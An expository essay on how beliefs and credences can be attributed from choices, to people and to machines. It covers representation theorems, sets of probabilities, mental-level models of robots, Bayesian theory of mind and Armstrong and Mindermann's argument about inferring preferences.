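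We can restore uniqueness by fixing either the set or the weights. Gilboa and Schmeidler fix the weights, which determines the set. We could instead fix the set, for instance by assuming that Fay takes seriously every proportion consistent with what we told her, and the weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would follow. But this assumes that she believed us, and Ellsberg points out that participants may wonder whether the experimenter has rigged the urn. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, 2004) derives a set from the preferences between two acts that never reverse when we mix both acts, in any proportion, with any third act. For Fay, this yields the range from 1/6 to 1/2, which is unique but wrong if she in fact considers everything from 0 to 2/3 possible.

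### Attitudes to risk

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which she develops in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), keeps a single coherent credence function and adds an attitude to risk. If a gamble yields x or a better outcome y, and the agent's credence in getting y is p, its value is

u(x) + r(p) × (u(y) − u(x))

The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the gamble's value is its expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is as cautious as the overconfident John, and she values a 50 per cent chance of an improvement at only a quarter of that improvement. This caution would not fade if she became rich, unlike the caution that comes from Bea's square-root utility. When a gamble has more than two outcomes, we start with the utility of the worst one and add each further improvement in utility, weighted by r applied to the agent's credence that she will do at least that well.

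The theory can explain Allais's choices without redescribing the outcomes. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². Act f, the certain million, is worth 1. Act g is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.09² × 1 = 0.9882, so the agent prefers f. In the other pair, f′ is worth 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 and g′ is worth 0.09² × 2 = 0.0162, so she prefers g′. But the theory can't explain Fay's choices. Whatever the agent's risk function, when two bets have the same pair of prizes, she prefers the one she thinks more likely to win. Fay would therefore again have to think red both more and less likely than black.

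Buchak's representation theorem yields a unique credence function and a unique risk function, but only for agents whose credences obey the laws of probability. John's choices determine only r(p), the result of applying the risk function to his credence, so without that restriction we could not distinguish his mixture of overconfidence and caution from ordinary coherent credences.

We also need to assume that an agent's attitude to risk is the same for all events. If we let people be more cautious about unfamiliar events, Fay could have a credence of exactly 1/3 in each colour. Her risk function for bets that depend on the unknown proportion would then turn 1/3 into 1/6 and 2/3 into 1/2.

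### A theorem for incoherent credences

Some people have beliefs that none of these theories can represent. Suppose Gil's credence that California will have a serious flood next year is 0.3, but his credence that an earthquake will cause a serious flood there next year is 0.4. He should not think the second more likely, because it can't happen without the first. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, notes that the usual alternatives to probability functions, including sets of such functions, still require at least as much credence in whatever follows from a proposition as in the proposition itself, while his own theorem does not.

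Elliott adapts Ramsey's method of measuring utilities first and then credences. His axioms apply only to gambles with two outcomes and to the outcomes themselves, so Gil can violate expected-utility theory in the rest of his preferences. Each prize includes the condition on which Gil wins it, so Elliott doesn't need Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions. For example, we offer Gil "a holiday in a year with a flood" if there is a flood, so we don't have to guess how a flood would affect the value of a holiday.

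If Gil satisfies the axioms, exactly one credence function fits his preferences. His credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, but they need not obey the other laws of probability. With prizes of utility 10 and 0, Gil values the gamble on the flood at 3 and the gamble on the earthquake at 4. The theorem therefore yields credences of 0.3 and 0.4, which match his real ones.

We can't use this theorem to interpret Fay, however, because she violates one of Elliott's axioms, which requires every gamble on a proposition to yield the same credence in it. A bet on black is worth 1/6 to her, which gives her a credence of 1/6 in black. But a bet against black is worth 1/2 to her, which gives her a credence of 1/2 in "not black" and therefore 1/2 in black. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory does cover Fay, but unlike Elliott's, it doesn't cover Gil. Neth has also proved a theorem for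 partly irrational agents that makes weak assumptions about their rationality.

Elliott's theorem needs some information about the agent's mind. We must know in advance which propositions Gil has credences about, so Elliott accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly derive credences from preferences. We can use it to work out how strong each credence is once we know that Gil has one. We must also know which prizes Gil believes to imply which conditions, although Elliott considers using only implications obvious to any ordinary person. The theorem also assumes that Gil is risk-neutral. If he isn't, Elliott would have us use the preferences he would have if he were, which we can't observe.

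### What a set of probabilities says about someone's beliefs

Elliott doubts that ordinary people have a precise credence in everything they have an opinion about. If you are drawing from an old pack of cards with an unknown number missing, you probably have some confidence that the next card will be a heart. You probably also have some confidence that there will be more than 12 billion people in 2100. But it would be hard to say exactly how many times more confident you are in one than in the other. In *How to Read a Representor*, Elliott asks what we can learn about such beliefs from a set of probability functions.

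On the vagueness reading, each function in the set is one way of making the person's vague beliefs precise. Elliott finds this plausible if the functions are similar. Someone with a credence of 0.339 behaves much like someone with a credence of 0.341, so a person could easily resemble both. But if the credences in the set range from 0 to 1, the set includes the beliefs of someone who would pay nothing for a bet that pays a dollar if won and of someone who would pay the full dollar, and nobody closely resembles both.

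The problem also arises with a much narrower range, as in Fay's case. A function that gives black a probability of 1/6 gives a bet against black a 5/6 chance of winning, yet she values that bet as if the chance were 1/2. A function that gives black 1/2 values the bet on black more highly than she does. Since none of the functions explains both prices, it is hard to regard them all as more precise versions of what she believes.

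On the comparative reading, the set represents only comparisons, such as being more confident in one proposition than in another. Defenders of this reading disagree about what the functions must have in common for a comparison to hold. Suppose a magician gives Sally a coin that might be biased in any way. Every function in her set makes heads on the next toss at least as likely as heads on the next two tosses, but a function on which the coin always lands the same way makes the two equally likely. On the most common version, she is more confident in heads on the next toss, while on another she can't compare the two.

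Elliott's main objection is that two sets can agree on every comparison and still lead to different choices. Suppose Sally must choose between a bet that pays $1 if p is true and one that pays $2 if p is false. If her set gives p between 0.7 and 0.75, the first bet has the higher expected utility on every function, assuming that she values money in proportion to its amount. If it gives p between 0.55 and 0.6, the second does. Every function in both sets makes p more likely than not, so the comparisons are the same if p and its negation are the only uncertain propositions she considers. The objection is weaker if Sally, like John, also makes comparisons with lottery tickets, since these would distinguish the two sets. Elliott holds that theories of decision and evidence regularly use more information than comparisons supply, which gives us reason to take that information seriously, but he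 does not claim to refute the comparative view.

He proposes a functional reading, on which a set stands for whatever state best plays the role a theory gives that set. Two sets represent different beliefs if our best theories give them different roles in choosing or responding to evidence. We must consider the person's beliefs as a whole, because listing the range for each proposition can leave out something important. In the magician's case, both propositions have the range 0 to 1, but Sally has different attitudes to them.

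The functional reading lets us use evidence to separate the interpretations of Fay. Suppose we tell her, truthfully, that there are between 15 and 45 black balls. If her set already ran from 1/6 to 1/2, she learns nothing relevant, and a bet on black is still worth 1/6 to her. If her set ran from 0 to 2/3, it shrinks to the range from 1/6 to 1/2, and with the same weights as before the bet is now worth

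3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4

So her reaction can reveal something that no earlier choice between acts on the urn could have. This assumes that she believes us and that the news doesn't change her caution. Even then, we can't rule out Ellsberg's rule, because if her best estimate for black is still 1/3 and she still gives that estimate a weight of 1/2, the bet is again worth 1/4.

### When the attributed beliefs stop explaining anything

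A belief explains a person's choices only if it plays a part in several of them, so that we can use some of the choices to predict others. Fay's beliefs easily meet this condition, because once we know her utilities, we need only two numbers to predict how she ranks every act on the urn. We can use Gil's credence of 0.3 in a flood to predict how much he values simple gambles on a flood, whatever the prizes. But we can infer very little from it about his credence in an earthquake that causes a flood, whereas a coherent person with the same credence in a flood could give that earthquake a credence no higher than 0.3. Elliott accepts that his theorem explains and predicts less of an agent's preferences overall because its axioms cover only some of them.

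Suppose we gave up the axiom that Fay violates and let an agent's credence in an event vary from gamble to gamble. We could then say that Gil's credence in a flood is 0.3 when he could win a holiday and 0.6 when he could win a car. We could interpret any value he placed on a gamble, as long as it lay between the values of that gamble's two prizes. But we would derive each credence from the value he placed on one gamble, so it wouldn't help us predict the value he would place on another.

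Some people's credences may really depend on what they stand to gain. Ellsberg distinguishes a pessimist, who expects the worst, from a conservative person, who only acts as though the worst were somewhat more likely than her best estimate implies. He points out that we can't infer probabilities that are independent of the payoffs in either case. We would need other evidence to tell these people apart. For example, a pessimist who bet on black might be more surprised to see a black ball than a conservative person would be.

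An interpreter can also explain apparent incoherence by changing her account of what the person is choosing between. Suppose a treatment will cure 750 of 1,000 dying patients, and a doctor is more willing to give it if we say that 750 people will live than if we say that 250 will die. He knows that the two descriptions are equivalent. Elliott suggests that each description draws the doctor's attention to a different aspect of the outcome, so his two judgments concern different things. This is plausible, because we can see from each description which aspect he is likely to notice. If we didn't require such independent evidence, we could explain away any inconsistency in this way.

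The same caution applies when we decide which preferences to leave out. The tea drinker with circular preferences has no consistent utilities for his drinks, but we may still be able to find his credence in rain by offering him bets with holidays as prizes instead. This is an advantage over the rule on which one circular preference meant he had no beliefs. But we need a reason for excluding the drinks other than that they don't fit. If we could set aside any gamble that gave an awkward result, we could keep Fay's bet on black, ignore her bet against it, and report that her credence in black is exactly 1/6.

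## Interpreting machines: which systems can be assigned beliefs, and how uniquely

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a method of interpretation, the intentional stance, that applies as readily to machines as to people. We treat a system as a rational agent and work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality* quotes Dennett's view that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although we can discern it only by adopting this strategy and confirm it only by the strategy's success.

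Dennett stated the idea informally. To find out which systems we can interpret in this way, and how many sets of beliefs fit each, we need to define exactly what a system is and when beliefs make sense of its behaviour.

### Beliefs as sets of plausible worlds

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought it could be useful to ascribe beliefs to a machine even if nothing inside it resembles a belief. *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1994) develops this idea into a "mental-level model", which describes a system by its beliefs, desires and way of making decisions, and leaves out its program and mechanics.

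The interpreter starts with the system's protocol, which specifies what the system does in each of its internal states. In any state, the system has some information, such as a reading of its position, that is compatible with a number of possible worlds. Its beliefs are the worlds among these that it takes into account, which Brafman and Tennenholtz call plausible. The model has no credences, so a world is either plausible or not. The interpreter also needs to know the system's utilities and its decision criterion, the rule it uses to compare actions when it doesn't know which world it is in. She then looks for a non-empty set of plausible worlds that makes the observed behaviour best by that criterion.

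In *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a robot looking for a can in one of three places. In a version with only two places, A and B, the robot can recognise the can only from nearby. It can go straight to A and continue to B if the can isn't there, do the reverse, or head for a point between A and B from which it can see both. Its utility is 30 minus the number of metres it travels before it reaches the can.

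| Route | Can at A | Can at B | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to A | 20 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Between A and B | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Straight to B | 14 | 20 | 14 | 17 |

Suppose the robot's criterion is maximin, which selects the action with the best worst case. The robot should go straight to A if only A is plausible, straight to B if only B is plausible, and between them if both are. Each route fits exactly one set of plausible worlds, so we can infer the robot's beliefs from its path. A robot that compared averages would take the same routes.

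We can also use the model to predict what the robot will do. If the robot heads between A and B and then sees the can at B, we stop counting A as plausible and expect the robot to turn towards B.

### When a system has such beliefs, and when they are unique

A robot that walks in a circle before taking one of these routes would have done better in both worlds without the circle. No set of plausible worlds therefore makes its behaviour best, so the model assigns it no beliefs. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) identifies a class of "goal-seeking" agents for which a suitable model does exist.

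Whether we can interpret a robot also depends on the decision criterion we assume it uses. A robot that uses maximax, which selects the action with the highest best-case payoff, would never head between A and B, because whatever it believes, one of the direct routes could get it 20 instead of 18. If we see a robot take the middle route, we therefore can't find any beliefs for it that fit maximax. If it goes straight to A, maximax leaves open whether it also considers B plausible. *On the axiomatization of qualitative decision criteria* (1997) gives conditions under which we can ascribe beliefs to an agent with known utilities if we assume that it uses maximin. It also extends a representation theorem for maximin to several other criteria, including minimax regret, which selects the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available action.

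Even with a fixed criterion, the beliefs need not be unique. Suppose the can might also be in a cupboard that the robot passes after 5 metres on every route. The utility of finding it there is always 25, so adding this world changes neither the worst case of any route nor the order of the averages. A robot that heads between A and B may therefore consider the cupboard plausible or not. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) propose two criteria for choosing between models that fit equally well, and give conditions under which only one model remains. Their work on prediction uses the most general belief assignment, which makes the fewest assumptions about the agent. Under this assignment, the robot considers the cupboard plausible. But a robot that had ruled out the cupboard would walk the same way, so we can't tell from this choice which kind of robot we have.

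We also need to know what the robot wants before we can use the account to say what it believes. If the floor on the way to A were smoother and the robot valued this at 5 units, the direct route to A would have a worst case of 19, and the robot would take it even if it considered both places plausible. Brafman and Tennenholtz reply that people design machines for a purpose, so we can treat a machine as acting on its designer's goals. This is reasonable if we have a robot's specification and want to predict what it will do next. But as an explanation of what makes it true that the robot has beliefs, it relies on the designer's mind, and Byrne's example of a body under Martian control showed the problem this can cause.

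### How much does sensible belief change rule out?

So far, nothing connects the robot's beliefs in one internal state with its beliefs in the next. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest a restriction called admissibility. If the agent's new information is compatible with some of the worlds it considered plausible, it should now consider exactly those worlds plausible. If the new information rules them all out, the agent may adopt any beliefs compatible with the information.

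For agents that never forget anything, this is equivalent to ranking the possible starting situations. Suppose a robot ranks the can's possible locations, with A and B tied for first, C second and D third. At first it considers only A and B plausible. If it finds nothing at either place, it considers only C plausible, and it turns to D only if C is empty too. At every stage, its plausible worlds are the highest-ranked ones it has not ruled out.

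Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that requiring admissibility excludes hardly any systems. Suppose we can find beliefs that explain what a system does at the start, and again at each point where its information has ruled out everything it considered plausible. Then we can find beliefs for all its internal states that change in the admissible way. The proof assumes that the system has finitely many states, remembers everything and satisfies a version of the sure-thing principle. Requiring admissibility therefore reduces variety only slightly, but the fact that a system can be assigned admissible beliefs is weak evidence about what it really believes. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that some agents act as though their beliefs were admissible although their real beliefs are not.

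### Every system has an interpretation

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) attribute goals and beliefs together from behaviour alone, so the interpreter does not need to know the system's goal in advance. Dennett's intentional stance inspired their framework, but they do not claim to capture everything he meant by it.

In this framework, a system is a process that receives inputs and produces outputs in discrete steps, possibly at random. A thermostat, for example, receives a temperature and switches the heating on or off. The interpreter knows the system's policy, which specifies how likely each output is after any sequence of inputs and outputs, including sequences that never occur.

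The interpreter imagines an environment that responds to the system's outputs with new inputs. At each step, the environment may also produce a success signal, which the system doesn't see. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment, and it represents both how the system takes the world to work and what the system is trying to achieve. They allow the interpreter to attribute a teleo-environment to the system if no other policy would be more likely than the system's own to achieve success at least once in it. The real environment can be quite different, since a system may have false beliefs.

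On this definition, every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For instance, we can imagine an environment in which success never occurs. Every policy then has zero chance of success, so whatever the system does is optimal. We can therefore interpret a thermostat, a stone or a random number generator as having a goal it cannot achieve, and nothing it does could contradict that interpretation.

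We could try to exclude such cases by requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that exactly the deterministic systems, whose outputs never depend on chance, can meet this requirement. The random number generator fails because its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, those policies are optimal too, so the mixture isn't the only optimal policy. A deterministic system always passes because we can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. We would then interpret a thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees as believing that it would have no chance of success if it didn't, and a broken thermostat that never switches the heating on as believing that it would have no chance if it did.

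This kind of uniqueness is not determinacy, because the attributed state fixes the behaviour but not the other way round. In general, many environments single out the same policy. The credence functions that fit Dora's preferences were at least related by a simple formula, whereas these environments can be very different in character, as McGregor and colleagues note. They regard this freedom as a strength, because on their view we choose both whether to take the intentional stance and how to take it.

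The account fully satisfies the first half of the variety requirement, because it interprets everything. It also satisfies the second half in a thin sense. Two thermostats that behave differently always differ in at least one permissible attribution, namely the one on which each believes it must do exactly what it does. Every deterministic system can be given beliefs this way. Unlike the uniform rule, this attribution takes behaviour into account, but it only restates it. Suppose we have watched a thermostat at temperatures above 15 degrees and want to know what it will do at 10. If we think it wants to keep the room near 20 degrees and believes that heating warms the room, we can predict that it will switch the heating on. If we think it believes that it must do whatever it does, we can't predict anything.

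McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet distinguish the better or more natural attributions from the other permissible ones. They doubt that it would often be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does. They also see their result as a challenge to anyone who hopes to tell from behaviour alone whether a system is an agent. Assumptions about which goals and beliefs are likely, such as those statistical methods add, would be further side information.

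### Beliefs that update correctly

Another way to narrow the choice is to require that the attributed beliefs respond correctly to evidence. In 2021, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor introduced consistent Bayesian interpretations, which assign beliefs to a system's internal states. If an input moves the system from one state to another, the beliefs assigned to the second state must follow by Bayes' rule from the earlier beliefs and the input. McGregor and colleagues report that a system can fairly easily have such an interpretation, and that a system with one also has others.

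A simple counter illustrates both points. It goes up by 1 when it registers a red ball and down by 1 when it registers a blue one. We could interpret it as having beliefs about whether the balls come from a large urn in which two thirds are red or one in which two thirds are blue. Each red ball then doubles the odds in favour of the first urn and each blue ball halves them. If 0 represents even odds, 2 represents odds of 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.8. But we could also take the proportion to be three quarters. Each red ball then triples the odds, and 2 represents a credence of 0.9. On both interpretations, the counter follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

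In the newer framework, updating takes an unexpected form. Suppose a robot has to make a lamp flash at least once but can't see the lamp. Its first attempt has a 90 per cent chance of working. If the attempt worked, the left button will now make the lamp flash again, but if it failed, only the right button will make it flash. The robot should press the right button, because this guarantees at least one flash, while pressing the left leaves a 10 per cent chance of none.

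If we update the robot's beliefs in the ordinary way, it is 90 per cent confident that the first attempt worked. But with that belief and a desire for the lamp to flash from now on, it would press the left button. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always update the attributed state by conditioning on the system's outputs and inputs and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering. The robot is then certain that its first attempt failed, which explains why it presses the right button.

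We can also keep ordinary updating if we redefine the goal from the start so that only the first flash counts. The robot then has a credence of 0.9 that its attempt worked, but ignores this possibility because it would have nothing left to gain if it had. Both interpretations imply the same behavior, but on this one the robot is fairly confident that the lamp has flashed, while on the other it is certain that the lamp hasn't. As with Cleo's money in sickness and in health, a change in how likely the agent thinks a possibility is can be offset by a change in how much is at stake in it.

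Value-laden filtering can fail when a system does only as well as its limitations allow. In one version of a classic problem, a driver needs to take the second of two exits. The exits look alike, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she takes the first, and if she never exits, she misses both. The best she can do is exit with probability 1/2 each time, which gives her a 1/4 chance of success. If her beliefs were updated after she passed the first exit, she would be certain to take the next one, but she still takes it only half the time. McGregor and colleagues use a problem of this kind to show that a state which makes sense of a limited system's behaviour may not update as their theorem describes. The example also shows that acting at random can be uniquely best for a system without memory, which is never the case for a system without limitations.

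### Working backwards from what an agent heard

A machine that answers questions provides more direct evidence about its beliefs. In *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, Nittka and Booth (2008) assume that we know what information an agent received, and at least some of what it believed and did not believe after each message. They try to reconstruct the agent's initial belief state to work out beliefs that this record leaves out.

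The agent has core beliefs, which it never gives up, and a list of the messages it has received. To determine what it believes, it starts from the core beliefs and goes through the list from newest to oldest. It adds each message that is consistent with what it has accepted so far and skips the rest.

Suppose a travel assistant says that the bridge is open. We tell it that the bridge is closed, and then that the ferry is running if and only if the bridge is closed. It now agrees that either the bridge is open or the ferry is running. It may have accepted that the bridge is closed and concluded that the ferry is running. But it may instead have a core belief that the bridge is open, in which case it ignored our news and concluded that the ferry is not running. Both explanations fit what we told it and what it said, but they attribute opposite beliefs to it about the bridge and the ferry.

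Nittka and Booth prove that if a record has any explanation, it has infinitely many. But among the core beliefs that fit, there is always a weakest one, which all the others imply. Their method selects it and constructs a suitable list of earlier messages to go with it. For the travel assistant, the weakest core is empty, so the method selects the explanation in which the assistant accepted our news. If the agent follows the assumed procedure, it will reject every message the method predicts it will reject, but it may also reject some that the method predicts it will accept.

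A conclusion about an agent's beliefs is safe if adding its opposite to the record leaves no possible explanation of that record. Suppose the assistant hears that the bridge is open and then agrees with a sentence we don't understand. After hearing that the ferry is running, it no longer agrees with that sentence. We can be sure that it previously believed the ferry was not running. If the news had been compatible with its beliefs, or if it had rejected the news, it would have kept all those beliefs and still agreed with the sentence.

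The record may also be incomplete. Suppose the assistant hears that the bridge is open and believes that the ferry is running, then hears again that the bridge is open and believes that the ferry is not running. No initial state explains this, but we can explain it if somebody told the assistant in between that the ferry doesn't run when the bridge is open. Allowing for missing messages makes more behaviour interpretable, but the weakest core belief can only stay the same or weaken, so we may learn less about the agent.

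The method does not meet the requirement of little input, since the interpreter learns some of the agent's beliefs directly and assumes that the agent is sincere and follows this particular procedure. Even with this input, it rarely achieves determinacy. We might know everything the agent believes after each message and still be unable to tell which of those beliefs it would give up. Nittka and Booth concede that "hardly any safe conclusions can be drawn". Their method does extend variety, because it makes no use of desires. It could therefore interpret an agent without desires, such as a Zen monk, if the agent was willing to talk.

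### Agents with limited memory and time

If we represent an agent's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Jago argues that Dennett's stance has the same fault, since it implies that a student who understands the rules of logic and wants to answer truthfully should get full marks in her first logic exam.

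Dennett suggested starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as necessary. Jago doubts that we have a systematic way to do this. A single limit on how complex a sentence an agent can understand, or on how many steps of reasoning it can manage, would not fit a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem. She may have very complex beliefs about that theorem and much simpler ones about other parts of mathematics. Jago's own principle is that we should not ascribe a belief to an agent whose cognitive limitations would prevent it from assenting to that belief.

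In *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues present a model and a logic for groups of limited reasoners who attribute beliefs to each other. The model shows that these attributions can be incorrect.

An interpreter can misinterpret a machine even if she knows what information it has and which rules of inference it uses. Suppose a machine can store only four sentences. Three of them are that the bridge is closed, that if the bridge is closed the ferry is running, and that if the bridge is closed the road is busy. This leaves room for one conclusion. The machine first infers that the ferry is running, then overwrites that with the conclusion that the road is busy, and keeps alternating between the two. An interpreter who assumes that it began with the road will attribute the wrong conclusion to it at every step.

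If an agent has bounded memory, an interpreter's attributions are not guaranteed to be correct, even in the limit. The interpreter can solve this by also attributing a reasoning strategy, which determines the order in which the agent draws its conclusions. If she knows the strategy, her attributions become correct in the limit, though she may need time to catch up if her own memory is limited.

We may be able to read a machine's strategy from its program without circularly presupposing what the machine believes. This requires much more than a record of behaviour, because the interpreter must also know the machine's initial information, its rules and the size of its memory. With this knowledge, she can say, for example, that at a given moment the machine believes that the ferry is running but does not believe that the road is busy, although it has enough information to infer both.

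## Inferring beliefs statistically from observed actions

When several sets of beliefs fit what an agent does, we can still ask which of them is most probable. Psychologists and computer scientists do this with an approach called Bayesian theory of mind. It needs a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. It also needs a prior, which specifies how probable each combination of beliefs and desires is before we see the agent do anything. Bayes' rule then takes us backwards from the action:

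Pr(belief, desire | action) ∝ Pr(action | belief, desire) × Pr(belief, desire)

The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

### How the prior settles what Ana believes

Suppose Ana's credence in rain is either 0.8 or 0.2, and getting wet would lower her utility by either 2 or 8 units. Carrying the umbrella lowers it by 1, as before, so she takes the umbrella if her credence multiplied by the loss from getting wet is greater than 1. Two observers, Hugo and Ines, both start with a probability of 0.3 that her credence is 0.8. But Hugo comes from a town where 10 per cent of people would lose 8 units by getting wet, and Ines from a town where 90 per cent would. They see Ana take the umbrella.

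| Credence in rain | Cost of getting wet | Product | Hugo's probability | Ines's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

Hugo concludes that Ana expects rain with a probability of 0.81, while Ines gives this a probability of 0.32. They attribute different beliefs to Ana even though they began with the same opinion about her credence and differed only about what people want.

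Further evidence can drive Hugo and Ines apart here, although it often brings people with different priors closer together. Suppose we give Ana a heavier umbrella, which lowers her utility by 2 if she carries it, and she leaves it at home. This rules out the second row. The two remaining rows have the same product, so no choice of this kind will favour one over the other. Hugo's probability that Ana expects rain is now 0.79, and Ines's is 0.05.

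So the method always gives a definite answer, but where the behaviour doesn't settle a question, the answer comes from the prior, which is a large piece of side information about minds. Hugo could defend his prior by pointing to the people he grew up with, but he would first have to know what those people wanted.

### The student and the food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people interpret each other in this way. In one of their animations, a hungry student leaves his office. The campus has two parking spots, which any of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) may use. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back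 to the Korean one. The 16 participants who rated this scene judged that he liked Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck never appeared, and that he had wrongly thought it was probably in the far spot.

The model yields the same conclusion from three assumptions: the student notices everything in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally, and usually takes the action with the highest expected utility, where each step slightly lowers his utility. His desires stay the same throughout, and the prior is spread roughly evenly over the possible desires and initial beliefs.

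We learn more from the student's walk than from Ana's umbrella because we see him act after he has looked. Once he can see the far spot, we can infer from the first assumption what he believes about it, so his turning back shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. He must have walked past the Korean truck hoping for something better, which could only be the Mexican truck. It is harder to say how confident he was that it would be there. If a Mexican lunch is worth 4 units more to him than a Korean one and the detour lowers the total by 1, he needed a credence above 0.25. If the Mexican lunch is worth only 2 units more, he needed a credence above 0.5.

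Baker and colleagues ran two experiments with many such scenes, and report that the model accurately captured participants' ratings in both. In the first, participants rated the agent's desires and beliefs. In the second, they reasoned about what the agent had seen and what was really there. In one rival model, the agent knows where every truck is, so the model can't represent a false belief. In another, walking takes no effort. A third linked the ratings directly to the direction of movement, without mental states, and needed 10 fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 for the second.

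These results concern the observers, since the student is a triangle moving across a screen and has no beliefs for the ratings to match. Baker and colleagues also set the parameter for how reliably he picks the best action by fitting it to participants' judgements. If everyone in Ines's town shared her prior, a model with that prior would predict their judgements about Ana very well, even if Ana was certain that it would rain.

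### The beliefs people mention

In their experiment with keys hidden in boxes, Ying and colleagues asked 41 participants to rank three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one to describe her.

The model measures a statement's accuracy by how probable it is given everything the player has done. Causal relevance depends on whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and whether the belief would have been enough to produce the action. Suppose the player opened box 2, found it empty, and is now walking to box 1. "She thinks box 2 is empty" is almost certainly true, but "she thinks there is a blue key in box 1" explains the walk much better.

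| What the model used | Correlation with people's rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

Ying and colleagues chose only plausible statements, because they expected people to reject false ones, so accuracy could have little effect on the rankings. The low figure for accuracy therefore does not mean that people are indifferent to the truth. Ying and colleagues also fitted the weights to the same rankings. Still, the beliefs people mention are a selected sample, and a theory of what the player believes must also cover those nobody would bother to mention.

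To test whether attributions are true, we need agents whose beliefs are on record. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* uses simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places and may wrongly believe that some are closed. If a pedestrian used to visit a place often but has recently stayed away, this suggests that she thinks it is closed. The inference is safe in the simulation because preferences never change, whereas a real person who stops going to a café may be tired of it. As the researchers point out, data about real people come without labels for their beliefs, so we can't tell whether a model has found the beliefs or something in the behaviour that correlates with them.

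### Goals and ways of planning

These models assume that the agent is approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy for every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, so she would learn nothing by watching for longer.

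Every reward function is then compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Suppose Ana's policy is to take an umbrella whenever the forecast is rain. We would normally say that she wants to stay dry and plans sensibly, but there are at least three rivals:

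- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this policy whatever she wants.
- She wants only to follow this policy, and always does what is most rewarding at that moment.
- She hates following this policy, and always does what is least rewarding at that moment.

None of these is much more complex than the simplest explanation, whatever that is. Take the shortest program for any reward function and planner that fit Ana's behaviour. With a short addition, it can apply the planner to the reward function to get her policy, and with another it can turn the policy into any of the three rivals. We can also reverse both parts of the sensible explanation, so that Ana wants to get wet and plans as badly as she can. The program needs only two extra minus signs. (All this assumes an ordinary programming language. In a contrived one, the sensible explanation could have the shortest program of all.)

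So far, the rivals and the simplest explanation are nearly tied. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible explanation of a real person is considerably more complex than the rivals. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate description of a human planner would have to include many such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, as they do about Allais's example, so we cannot tell from a person's policy alone which of her choices to count as mistakes.

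Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who successfully interpret each other must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions serve the same purpose as Lewis's principle of charity.

### Does the argument apply to beliefs?

Armstrong has extended the point to beliefs. He argues that if an agent is not perfectly rational, an interpreter has to specify the irrationality herself, and she then prescribes the agent's beliefs more than she discovers them.

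In the original argument, any false beliefs are part of the planner. To test the extension, we can instead divide Ana into her beliefs, her reward function and a decision rule that turns both into a policy. The first result clearly still holds, because whatever beliefs we assign to her, there is a decision rule that ignores them.

The result about simplicity also applies to beliefs. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.8 in rain and maximises expected utility. On a reversed interpretation, her credence in rain is 0.2, but her decision rule swaps the credences in rain and no rain before calculating expected utility. Both interpretations yield the same policy, and the reversed one needs a program that is longer only by the swap instruction. We therefore can't determine whether Ana expects rain by preferring simpler interpretations.

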